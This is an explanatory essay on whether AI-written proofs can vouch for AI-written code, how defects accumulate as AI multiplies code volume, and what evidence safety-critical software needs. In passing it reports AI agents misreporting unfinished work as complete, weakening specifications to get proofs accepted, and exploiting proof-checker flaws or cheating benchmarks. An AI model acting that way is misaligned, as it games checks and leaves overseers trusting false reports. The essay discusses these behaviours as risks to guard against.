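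Results for reverts and static warnings are much less stable. Whether AI-written code does better or worse depends on the product, the analyser and the comparison group, so a single ratio for all AI-written code has little meaning. Projects also differ greatly, so a company deciding how closely to check AI-written changes would learn more from its own records than from an average over other people's repositories.

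Google is well placed to do the missing study because it already knows who wrote each byte of its code and monitors the programs as they run. If its engineers traced each serious failure to the lines that caused it, they could compare failures per hour of use for AI-written and human-written code of the same age and purpose.

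## Can AI-written proofs vouch for AI-written code?

AI-written proofs can show that AI-written code meets its specification, but nothing beyond that. Such proofs have become very cheap. In October 2026 a company reported that a language model had proved 1,007 small Rust programs correct, at an average of $1.35 per theorem. The weak point is now the specification, which may leave out requirements or state the wrong ones. The evidence so far comes from proofs, tests and fuzzing, and doesn't show how often verified AI-written programs fail in use.

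### A program that comes with its proof

The physicist Max Tegmark describes the basic idea in *Provably Safe AI* and calls it vericoding:

1. A person writes a formal specification.
2. A language model writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification.
3. A small proof checker accepts or rejects the proof. After a rejection, the model gets the error message and tries again.
4. Once the checker accepts the proof, the person can use the program without reading its code.

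Nobody has to trust the model that wrote a proof, because a proof checker rejects invalid proofs no matter who wrote them. For this reason, Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proofs one of the best uses for language models. If a model invents nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model only has to try again. Coding agents often report unfinished work as complete, but a proof checker will reject a proof with a missing step whatever the agent reports.

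### What proof costs now

The largest AI-written proofs are in mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b, c and n satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved it in 1995, but nobody had written out his argument in enough detail for a computer to check. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, dozens of AI agents did this in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, with only occasional high-level instructions from a researcher. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had a five-year grant to do the same work.

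In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a second attempt. A team of 1,000 agents took 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens (the units of text a model produces) as the first attempt, and wrote a proof a seventh as long. These agents had a head start because they received a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the first proof. The shorter proof shows that line count is a poor measure of how much work a proof requires.

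The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is about 15,000 pages long. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced a computer-checked version of 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

The Feit–Thompson theorem, one part of that classification, allows a rough comparison between AI and human labour. The Chinese newspaper article *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) reports that 15 people took six years to formalise it originally. Researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere used AI to formalise the same theorem and three later ones in about seven months. They could learn from the earlier project, so the comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage, but the difference is still very large.

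### Why a theorem is easier to specify than a program

Everyone agrees on what Fermat's Last Theorem states. Anthropic used a separate tool to confirm that its agents had proved the statement already in Mathlib, Lean's community library. After that, it hardly mattered that nobody had read the proof's 13 million lines.

The classification has a longer statement, covering 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptions. A mistake in defining any of them could produce a valid proof of a different theorem, but mathematicians agree on the definitions. When Axiom's team found a problem in one published argument, it could use a different one because the conclusion it had to reach was fixed.

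Software often has no agreed statement of what it should do. For example, a library's staff and readers may disagree about whether its fine program should charge for days when the library is closed, or whether there should be a maximum fine, and next year's rules may be different. When a proof about the program fails, the code or the specification may be wrong. No proof checker can determine which, because the answer depends on what the library wants.

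### Scores on small programs

Most benchmarks of verified code use Lean, Dafny or Verus (which works on Rust). In Dafny and Verus, the programmer supplies hints such as invariants, and an automatic solver does much of the proof. Lean requires a more explicit proof.

In September 2025, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave ordinary language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs that they met the specifications (*A benchmark for vericoding*). The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The paper also reports that success on an older Dafny benchmark, where models only had to supply missing hints, had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. The 96% counts every task that at least one model solved. The best single model reached about 89%, according to a later thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive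 Inference* (2026).

VeriContest, published in May 2026, is a set of competitive-programming problems in Rust. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the best scores at the time, all from GPT-5.5 with one attempt per problem.

| Task | Success |
|---|---|
| Write the program | 92% |
| Write the specification | 48% |
| Prove a given program against a given specification | 14% |
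| Do all three from a description in English | 5% |

Five months later the proof task was essentially solved. Serbanuta's group translated the programs and specifications into Lean and had Claude Opus 5.5 write the proofs. The model proved all 1,325 theorems for all 1,007 problems in about 35 hours, for $1,792. Half of the proofs took 3.4 minutes or less.

One of the problems is to reverse the digits of a number. The program keeps the digits still to be moved, `cur`, and the result so far, `res`. For 123 the pair goes through these values:

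(123, 0) → (12, 3) → (1, 32) → (0, 321).

The model's invariant for this loop is that completing the computation from the current pair always gives the expected answer. This is true of all four pairs here, and it implies that `res` is the answer when `cur` reaches 0. Finding invariants used to take skilled human work, but the model found this one and wrote about 150 lines of proof in roughly two minutes.

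Part of the jump from 14% to 100% came from letting the agents submit each proof up to 40 times and revise it using Lean's error messages. The researchers therefore tested Opus 5.5 on the benchmark's own Verus task, using the 50 problems with the longest published proofs. It proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. It may have seen the published Verus proofs in training, but there were no existing Lean proofs of these theorems for it to memorize.

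Better models also mattered. On a sample of ten theorems, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none of those it tried. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved all ten at every effort setting except the lowest, for about $0.50 to $1 each.

Serbanuta's company sells verification, so it has an interest in good results, although anyone can recheck a Lean proof. The programs are also short, and the specifications already existed. Some specifications, like the one for reversing digits, describe nearly the same calculation as the program, which makes the proof easier.

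### An AI-written compression library

The best-known larger example is lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib. de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes how a general-purpose model wrote it in Lean with little human guidance, ran zlib's existing tests and proved theorems about the result. He gives neither its size nor its cost. The main theorem is that, for any data under one gigabyte and any compression level,

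decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

This guarantee is useful because it ensures that compressed files can be restored. But a program that compresses nothing would also satisfy it, since the equation holds for all data if both functions simply return their input. The theorem also does not cover damaged or malicious files that `compress` never produced. The existing tests help fill the first gap by checking that the library handles the zlib format.

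In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the researcher kirancodes removed the library's theorems and documentation, so that the code would not look verified, and had a Claude agent search it for bugs. After 105 million fuzzing runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the library's own Lean code. This is partly because Lean prevents most memory errors even in programs without proofs.

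The agent did find two bugs outside the proofs. The part that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had verified, believed whatever file size an archive claimed and could run out of memory. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n. On a 64-bit machine, sums wrap round to zero at 2⁶⁴, so for n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 it reserved

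24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) − 2⁶⁴ = 23 bytes

and then allowed far more data into that space. An archive of only 156 bytes could trigger this.

Much larger AI-written programs have no proof. De Moura mentions a C compiler of 100,000 lines that agents at Anthropic wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. It could compile Linux, but he judged in February 2026 that AI could not yet prove such a compiler correct.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

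A specification for a program that sorts a list of whole numbers might require only that, for any two positions i < j in the result r, r[i] ≤ r[j]. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. An empty list has no two positions, so no pair can be out of order, and the proof takes one line. Stronger specifications rule out this program but may still allow other incorrect ones.

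| The result must | A program that meets this | Result for 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| be in order | returns an empty list | nothing |
| also be as long as the input | returns only zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| also contain only numbers from the input | repeats the first number | 3, 3, 3 |
| also contain each number as often as the input does | has to sort | 1, 2, 3 |

The last specification allows only one result for each input, but it doesn't limit running time. A program could try every possible order until it found the right one, and a proof that it eventually finishes would be valid. For 20 numbers there are 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so at a billion orders a second the search could take 77 years.

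Specifications can also restrict the input too much. If a precondition requires a number to be both positive and negative, no input meets it, so every program satisfies the specification.

When its proof keeps failing, an agent that can edit the specification might weaken it without any bad intentions, because that may be the quickest way to get the checker to accept the proof. Serbanuta's agents could not do this because the checking system rejected any proof file that changed the theorem by even one character.

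### How good are AI-written specifications?

A high acceptance rate from a proof checker can be very weak evidence that code is correct. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced another group's method for generating Python programs through Dafny. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the samples on a set of simple problems, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked such things as whether the program would terminate, but not whether its answer was right. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification. These results were largely due to the method, whose example prompt had no postcondition either, so they don't show what models do when asked for a full specification.

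Vempaty's group also tested its own system, which does require a link to a specification. On one benchmark, 124 of 1,080 fully verified Rust samples (11%) still failed hidden tests, as did 229 of 1,545 (15%) on problems from VeriContest. Weak specifications are the obvious explanation, but errors in the translation to Rust or in the tests could have caused some failures.

Of 1,316 verified samples that had also passed the VeriContest tests, only 535 (41%) met all the benchmark's requirements, which include an adequate specification. Many of the others apparently had working code but inadequate specifications, and someone relying on the proof alone could not have known that.

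People write faulty specifications too. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) describes an audit in which three AI agents examined CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 Lean problems with specifications written by people. The audit found arguable errors in 80 of the 161, and the benchmark's creators accepted them all. The agents also wrote their own specifications, which were arguably valid for 87% to 99% of the problems, depending on the agent.

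The 99% in Sosso's study is much better than the 48% on VeriContest, but VeriContest runs each specification against test cases, while in Sosso's study the agents themselves mostly decided whether a specification was valid. The researchers checked the best agent's work for obvious errors. An agent that has misread a problem may well approve a specification with the same misreading, so 99% is probably too high.

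There are several ways to check a specification without relying on one reader:

- Run it on examples. A specification for sorting should accept 1, 2, 3 as the result for 3, 1, 2 and reject an empty list. Serbanuta's group validated 658 of its 1,007 translated specifications with correct and deliberately wrong cases. Agents reviewed the rest, though only a sample of some groups.
- Use a simple program as the specification. De Moura suggests that people and AI write a slow version that is obviously right, and that AI then write a fast one and prove that the two always agree.
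- Compare independent specifications. For 13 CLEVER problems, the agents found a reasonable reading of the description that differed from the official one. If one specification counts the day of borrowing as the first of the library's 14 days and another doesn't, a tool could find a loan on which they disagree and ask the librarian which is right.

None of these methods can find a requirement that nobody has thought of. De Moura also points out that a specification for a voting system or a medical device contains value judgements. Writing the specification formally makes those judgements easier to inspect, but someone still has to make them.

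### What a proof leaves to trust

Even with the right specification, a user of a verified program still relies on several things:

- The proof checker and its assumptions. Lean's core checker, called the kernel, is small, and Lean (2026) lists independent versions that people can use to cross-check it.
- The translation, if the proof concerns a copy of the program in another language. Serbanuta's group ran its Lean copies on 19,555 test cases from 105 problems, and they always gave the same output as the Rust originals. That is strong evidence but not a proof.
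- The compiler, the runtime and the hardware.
- The model of the outside world. A proof about library fines takes the return date as given, so if the clock on the librarian's computer is wrong, the program will correctly calculate the wrong fine.

A bug in Lean shows how compiled code can undermine a proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function that extracts part of a text. If the starting position was extremely large, Lean's logic defined the result as empty, but the compiled code returned the whole text. One Lean command, `native_decide`, lets a proof rely on the output of compiled code. The security company's researchers used it to "prove" that an empty text was equal to a non-empty one. Anything follows from a contradiction, so they could also "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

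The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days. This command adds an extra assumption to a proof, which anyone can see by using Lean to list the proof's assumptions. Anthropic's proof of the theorem relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, and Serbanuta's group banned the command.

Bugs in proof checkers matter more when AI writes the proofs. A person's honest mistake is unlikely to slip through a flaw in the checker. AI agents make huge numbers of attempts and keep whatever passes, so they are more likely to stumble on a flaw, or to exploit one they recognise. Bursuc's group had to add checks for ways its models cheated. Rechecking important proofs with a second, independent kernel is an easy precaution, but it would not catch an error in the specification or the runtime.

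### Will verification become ordinary practice?

Kleppmann predicts that AI-written proofs will be used to verify AI-written code. He argues that most companies have avoided proofs because they cost more than the bugs they would prevent. If AI removes most of that cost, proofs become worthwhile for far more software. AI also creates a need for them, because people cannot carefully read all the code that models produce. He would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code without one.

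Quick AI-written proofs also weaken the objection that every change to a program means repairing its proof. For one change to the seL4 kernel, that repair took about a person-year. If an agent can write a new proof in minutes, a company could reprove a small component every time it changed the code. Nobody has shown that this works for a system as complicated as seL4.

De Moura, who has a stake in the outcome as Lean's chief architect, goes further. He expects people to rebuild basic software such as encryption, databases and compilers with proofs, and to share the results so that each verified library helps everyone who builds on it. He writes that a proof, unlike a set of tests, "cannot be gamed." This is true of a valid proof, but the sorting example shows that a program can satisfy a bad specification without doing its job.

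The strongest objection is that AI has made only part of the work cheap. Suppose that a component's specification costs $10,000 in people's time and its proof costs $90,000. If AI makes the proof a hundred times cheaper, the total falls from $100,000 to $10,900, and further progress on proofs can save at most another $900. Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty will move to the specification, but thinks writing one is much easier than writing a proof by hand. He is probably right about encryption or compression, but this is less clear for a payroll system or a web shop, where working out the requirements may be most of the job and the requirements may change every month.

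Another objection is that proofs address only a limited share of the harm from software, since they cannot correct a mistaken specification like the one behind the 737 MAX crashes. Writing a specification formally might expose some of these mistakes, because it forces people to state their assumptions. Proofs are likely to help more with security, where coding errors matter most.

Verified components also have to fit together. De Moura argues that if each part has a proof against a shared specification, the whole is correct by construction. That holds only for properties the specifications cover, and only if every part has a proof. In lean-zip, the crash came from an unverified archive reader directly in front of the verified code.

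Verification will therefore probably become routine first in components that many programs share and whose purpose hardly changes. Serbanuta's group says it does not yet know how far its success will carry over to customers' code, for which people or agents must write the specifications from scratch. A good test would be to verify a few hundred shared components, deploy them and trace each later failure to the code, the specification or something outside the proof.

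## Does AI-written code change the long-run trend?

Nobody yet knows whether AI-written code will leave the world's software with more defects or fewer. AI has helped to multiply the amount of new code, and AI-written code seems to have roughly as many defects per line as code written by people. The outcome therefore depends mostly on how fast people and AI remove defects. So far, AI has sped up finding defects much more than fixing them. More defects need not mean more failures, because most defects almost never cause one.

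### A formula for the stock of defects

Consider all the defects in one company's software. Let V be the amount of new code the company releases each year, in thousands of lines, and d the number of defects per thousand lines of that code. Let r be the share of all existing defects that people find and fix each year. If the stock of defects is S, the company adds V·d defects a year and removes r·S. The stock stops changing when these are equal, which gives

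S = V·d/r.

Suppose the company releases a million lines a year (V = 1,000) with 5 defects per thousand lines, and removes 20% of the stock of defects each year. It adds 5,000 defects a year, so the stock settles at 5,000/0.2 = 25,000.

Now suppose AI triples the volume of new code and lowers its defect density by 10%. The company then adds 3,000 × 4.5 = 13,500 defects a year. If it still removes 20% of the stock each year, the stock will rise towards 67,500. To hold the stock at 25,000, the company would have to remove 54% a year, 2.7 times the old share. That factor of 2.7 is 3 × 0.9, so it doesn't depend on the starting figures.

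The stock of defects responds slowly. It would be 33,500 after one year and about 45,700 after three, so the company's records could look tolerable for some time even though the stock would eventually nearly triple. Coding agents have been in wide use for only a short time, so the lack of an obvious disaster so far is weak evidence that the stock is under control.

### How fast is the volume growing?

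People and agents made 34.3 billion commits on GitHub in the year to September 2026, 2.7 times the 12.9 billion made the year before, according to company annual report figures cited in Rojas (2026), *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. Growth was faster towards the end of the period. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* reports that the latest monthly total was 7.4 billion commits, six times as many as a year earlier, and that merged pull requests had quadrupled.

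Agents account for much of the growth in pull requests on GitHub. They opened 110 million in September, about six times as many as in March, and their share of the total rose from 17% to more than 40%. These figures imply that pull requests without a detected agent also increased, from around 90 million to as many as 165 million. GitHub can't detect every agent, so some of that increase may also come from agents.

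The number of commits is a poor measure of V, however. An agent may make many small commits where a person would have made one, and much of the new code on GitHub belongs to experiments that nobody will ever use. But agents' pull requests are slightly more likely than others to change several files (87% compared with 79%). The volume of code that people run has probably grown less than the number of commits, but how much less is unknown.

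The evidence on d is no better. In working projects, the odds that a change would need a fix within 30 days were about 1.6 times as high for AI-written changes as for human-written ones, while the direction of Google's ratios varied by measure. A quick fix also removes a defect, so a high fix rate could partly mean that people repair AI-written code sooner. If d were 1.6 times as high and V had tripled, the company would need to remove defects 4.8 times as effectively as before.

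### Finding is outrunning fixing

The removal rate r is the share of existing defects found in a year multiplied by the share of those that are fixed. Suppose people used to find 25% of the defects and fix 80% of what they found, which gives the 20% in the example. If AI triples the share found to 75% but developers still fix the same number, the share fixed falls to about 27%. r stays at 20%, and more known defects are left unfixed.

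Something like this has happened in open-source software. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 projects and knew of 97 patches, according to a copy of its dashboard on Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists. By late November, the totals were 5,087 vulnerabilities and 629 patches. If the two counts are comparable, the patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but there were still between six and seven new reports for each new patch. Some of this gap is ordinary delay, because flaws take time to repair.

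Anthropic's Project Glasswing records are unreliable. In September, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) noted that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches, while its detailed list showed 202. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) had already said that the data looked odd and that Anthropic would not release the details.

Part of the delay comes before the project's maintainers (the people who look after its code) hear of a flaw. In September, fewer than 10% of Anthropic's findings had reached a maintainer, because people had to check each one first. Garrity found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft in which similar checking reduced thousands of raw AI findings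 to 99 reports for six projects. Such checking shifts a great deal of work from the maintainers to somebody else.

Most open-source maintainers have little time to spare. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) quotes an estimate that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week and that some now get hundreds at once. By the same estimate, each report can take two to eight hours, so two hundred would take 400 to 1,600 hours, or 10 to 40 working weeks. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, normally gets six or seven vulnerability reports a month. It got more than 30 between mid-December and mid-January, according to the OpenJS Foundation's *AI is stress testing open source*.

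AI-generated vulnerability reports have improved but still burden maintainers. In early 2026, curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports because so many were AI-generated nonsense. By October most of the nonsense had gone, but curl's lead developer writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) that plausible reports take longer to assess. He says they are usually right about the code but often wrong about whether the mistake matters for security. Garrity's figures support this. Where both ratings were available, Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical in severity, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way.

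### Can AI write the patches too?

If models can find thousands of flaws, they can presumably help fix them. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which supports open-source projects, asks people who report flaws to have their model write and test a fix. CNCF's *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) adds that maintainers may get a better fix by directing a model themselves, since they know the code.

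How much automatic patches help depends on which part of the job takes maintainers the most time. Stenberg says that assessing a report takes hours to days, and that the fix is usually quick once he has confirmed the flaw. For curl, automatic patches would speed up only the quicker part of the job. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* reports that other maintainers have told the company they need more time to design patches, and that some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Automatic patches would help these maintainers more.

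Patches can also introduce defects. If a fraction b of fixes each add one new defect, the net removal rate is r(1 − b). With b at one in seven, the figure from experiments Hatton cites, a company that fixes 54% of its defects a year removes a net 46%. If half of all AI-written patches added a defect, the company would need twice as many patches as it would if none did, and maintainers would have to review them all. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, the agents' repairs helped overall but also broke some working features. The tasks were artificial, though, so the results don't give a value of b for security patches in real projects.

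Review is the main protection against bad patches. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the agent-written pull requests merged in public repositories in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the 14% that is normal for human-written pull requests.

The independence of the reviews is less clear. For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the one who had asked the agent to write it. The equivalent figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that person counts as a reviewer or as the author. Agarwal's group then analysed what programmers write about the subject on blogs and forums, and concluded that a team's expertise and the way it organises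 reviews determine whether agents improve its software or make it worse. Nobody has tested this theory yet, but it fits the formula, in which AI can raise or lower r.

### Rewriting old code

AI also makes it cheap to replace code that already works. Deleting old code removes its defects, but the replacement brings new ones. Suppose a program stays the same size and its owners replace a share q of the code each year. Defects now leave the program at a rate of r + q, and the average defect density settles at

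d·q/(r + q).

If new code has 5 defects per thousand lines and programmers remove 20% of the remaining defects each year, replacing 5% of the program a year gives an average of 1.0 defects per thousand lines. Replacing half of it a year gives about 3.6. The second average is higher because less of the code is old enough for anyone to have found its defects, not because the programmers are more careless.

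Finding defects faster reduces the harm a rewrite does to reliability. If 20% of the remaining defects are removed each year, about 11% of the original defects are left after ten years. If AI tools raise the removal rate to 50%, new code reaches 11% in a little over three years. A rewrite may increase failures more than it increases defect density, because it introduces new defects that often cause failures.

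Rahman's team found no clear sign that people discard AI-written code faster than other code. The ease of rewriting code is therefore more a future danger than an established cause of trouble.

### Translating C into Rust

A rewrite may be worthwhile if the new language rules out a class of defects. A 200,000-line C program would have about 200 memory-safety vulnerabilities at the density Google estimates for Android's C and C++ code. A Rust program of the same length would be expected to have fewer than one, even at ten times the density Google has observed in Rust.

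Suppose the translation also introduces one new mistake in behaviour for every 2,000 lines, or 100 in total. The program would then have half as many defects as before and be much harder to attack. But it might fail more often for ordinary users, who rarely triggered the memory errors but may run into the new mistakes every day. Ubuntu had this kind of trouble with the Rust version of its date program. Old C code may also have fewer memory errors left than Google's average suggests, which would reduce the benefit of translating it.

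Researchers are now trying to get agents to translate whole projects. *ORBIT* (2026) is a system for translating C autonomously, *Req2Rust* (2026) works on C++, and *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) deals with interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. The subtitle of *From C to Idiomatic Rust* (2026) compares its approach to the ship of Theseus, whose planks the Athenians replaced one by one.

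AI is better suited to translation than to most programming, because the old program supplies an answer to check against for any input. An agent can run both versions on millions of inputs and investigate every difference. This finds only the differences that those inputs trigger. It also preserves the old program's mistakes, so a perfect translation of the library program into Rust would keep its 28-day February.

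The phrase "safe Rust" matters in these projects because a tool can translate C line by line into Rust's unsafe blocks, where the compiler checks much less, which leaves many of the old memory errors intact. To judge a translation, it would help to know how much of it is unsafe, how often it behaves differently from the original, and how many defects people have found after a year or two of use. A high score on the original program's tests provides only some of this information.

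### Programs that fail together

The formula treats every defect as equally easy to find. This is a serious simplification if AI both writes and checks the code, because a model may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

Engineers met a similar problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote on each answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is about

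3 × (1/1,000)² = 3 in a million.

If all three fail on the same inputs, voting achieves nothing and the failure rate remains 1,000 in a million.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence in 1986. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification without talking to one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together far more often than chance would explain. The students had made mistakes in the same difficult places, particularly certain geometric calculations.

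Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the same kind of entrance test that the students' programs had to pass, and 27 of those never failed on a million inputs. But on 429 inputs, at least two programs failed together, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The standard deviation of that prediction is about 10.7, so the result was about 29 standard deviations too high.

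The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 can contain them. Programs written in different languages by different companies' models made the same mistake.

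Ron and colleagues still recommend voting, because it reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Most of that improvement came from outvoting one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged about 173 failures. Voting protects poorly against mistakes that many programs share. The published counts suggest that about 18 programs failed on nearly the same 419 inputs, and a group of three that includes two of those programs will fail on those inputs despite voting.

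A larger study reached a similar result with short programs. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied twelve models' solutions to 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among five solutions raised the share that passed every test from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain expected if the solutions had failed independently, which implies that independent failures would have raised the share to about 95%. When all the solutions came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Using different models helped more than using different programming languages or prompts.

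Some of this correlation arises because certain inputs are hard for people as well as models, so that part isn't evidence of a blind spot peculiar to the models. But correlated errors make a vote among the models less reliable, whatever their cause.

Shared mistakes can greatly increase the stock of defects. Suppose the company that adds 13,500 defects a year uses AI tools that remove 54% of the ordinary ones each year. Suppose also that a tenth of new defects are of a kind the tools nearly always miss, so only 2% of those are removed each year. The stock of ordinary defects would settle at 12,150/0.54 = 22,500, and the stock of hard ones at 1,350/0.02 = 67,500. This would take decades, but the hard defects would eventually make up three-quarters of the total. The company's monthly figures would look excellent throughout, because they would cover almost entirely ordinary defects.

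If a popular model tends to write a certain flaw, that flaw appears in many separate programs. An attacker who learns of the tendency can search for the flaw in other programs. Defenders can do the same, and can fix many programs after a single discovery if someone maintains those programs.

### Two forecasts

Optimists and pessimists can agree about the volume of code and still predict opposite results. Both of these hypothetical forecasts start from the company with 25,000 defects.

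| | Volume of new code | Defects per line | Removal rate | Eventual stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 3 times | half | 3 times | 12,500 |
| Pessimistic | 3 times | 1.2 times | unchanged | 90,000 |

Optimists expect safer languages, easier proofs of correctness and better models to reduce defects in new code, and they expect AI to repair old code as fast as it finds flaws there. Pessimists expect AI agents to repeat one another's mistakes, and a few tired volunteers to face a growing backlog of bug reports.

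Both may be right about different software. Mozilla has paid staff who can repair hundreds of Firefox bugs in a month, so the optimistic removal rate is believable for Firefox. Most of the vulnerabilities Anthropic reported to open-source projects still had no confirmed patch. Software that a company wrote for itself and no longer maintains may have a removal rate close to zero, and AI now makes it easy to produce more such software.

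Several figures would show which forecast is nearer the truth:

- The number of lines added to and deleted from programs that people use, which would replace counts of commits.
- The number of defects per thousand lines in AI-written and human-written code of the same age, after equally thorough searches. The Linux kernel's tags are a start. If the number of bugs traced to each release began to rise faster than the amount of new code, that would suggest that defect density was increasing.
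- The share of AI-written patches that need another fix later.
- The share of confirmed vulnerabilities still open after 90 days.

The last of these would give the earliest warning, because a project can measure it every month, while the defects in this year's code may take a decade to find.

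## What evidence does safety-critical code need, and can AI-written code supply it?

Safety-critical code needs evidence in proportion to the harm it could cause, and developers can produce much of that evidence for AI-written code. Tests, coverage measurements and proofs work the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Independent review is harder, because it depends on people who understand the code and make different mistakes from its author. Even for code written by people, no practical amount of testing can show that it meets the strictest reliability targets. The standards therefore rely on evidence about how developers worked, although such evidence has never established a failure rate.

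### Numerical targets

*AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, limits the probability of each kind of failure according to its effects. A catastrophic failure, which kills two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, should have an average probability of about 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. The limit is about 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous failure, which might kill or seriously injure a few people, and about 10⁻⁵ for a major one, which might cause lesser injuries. No single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

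Even if a critical system fails on average only once in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). Each aircraft also has many critical systems, and their risks add up, so requiring a rate this low is less extreme than it sounds.

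IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* lists the failure rates allowed at each level. Level 1 allows 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, and each further level is ten times stricter, so level 4 allows 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸. For systems that act only on demand, level 4 allows one failure per 10,000 to 100,000 demands.

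Some nuclear targets are far stricter. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that the protection system of the Sizewell B reactor needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, and the one for the UK EPR, a reactor later proposed for Britain, needed 10⁻⁹. They found it discouraging that the requirement had become a hundred times stricter while methods of showing that a system met it had not kept pace.

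### The limits of testing

If a program's failure rate is a constant λ, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is exp(−λt). Suppose that testers see no failures and want to rule out a rate of λ or higher. They need a test so long that a program with that rate would pass with a probability of only α:

exp(−λt) = α, so t = −ln(α)/λ.

For 99% confidence, α is 0.01 and −ln(α) is about 4.6. Showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour therefore takes about 4.6 billion hours of testing, or roughly 525,000 years. The same formula gives the test times for the FAA's other limits.

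| Worst effect of a failure | Limit per hour | Failure-free testing, one copy | With 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 192 days | 4.6 hours |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 53 years | 19 days |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 5,250 years | 5.3 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 525,000 years | 525 years |

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion in 1993 by asking how long testers would have to wait for a failure. Their example was a system that fails on one in a billion ten-hour flights. Even if testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

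Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone with no prior opinion should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. Under their assumptions, the chance of a further t hours without one is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After a program runs for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without failing is 50%, and the chance that it will run another billion is about one in a million. Anyone who is confident of a billion failure-free hours after such a test must already have been confident before it began.

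Fixing defects during the test improves the program, but with diminishing returns. In one command and control system, the total test time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the estimate at that point, presumably because the remaining defects caused failures less often.

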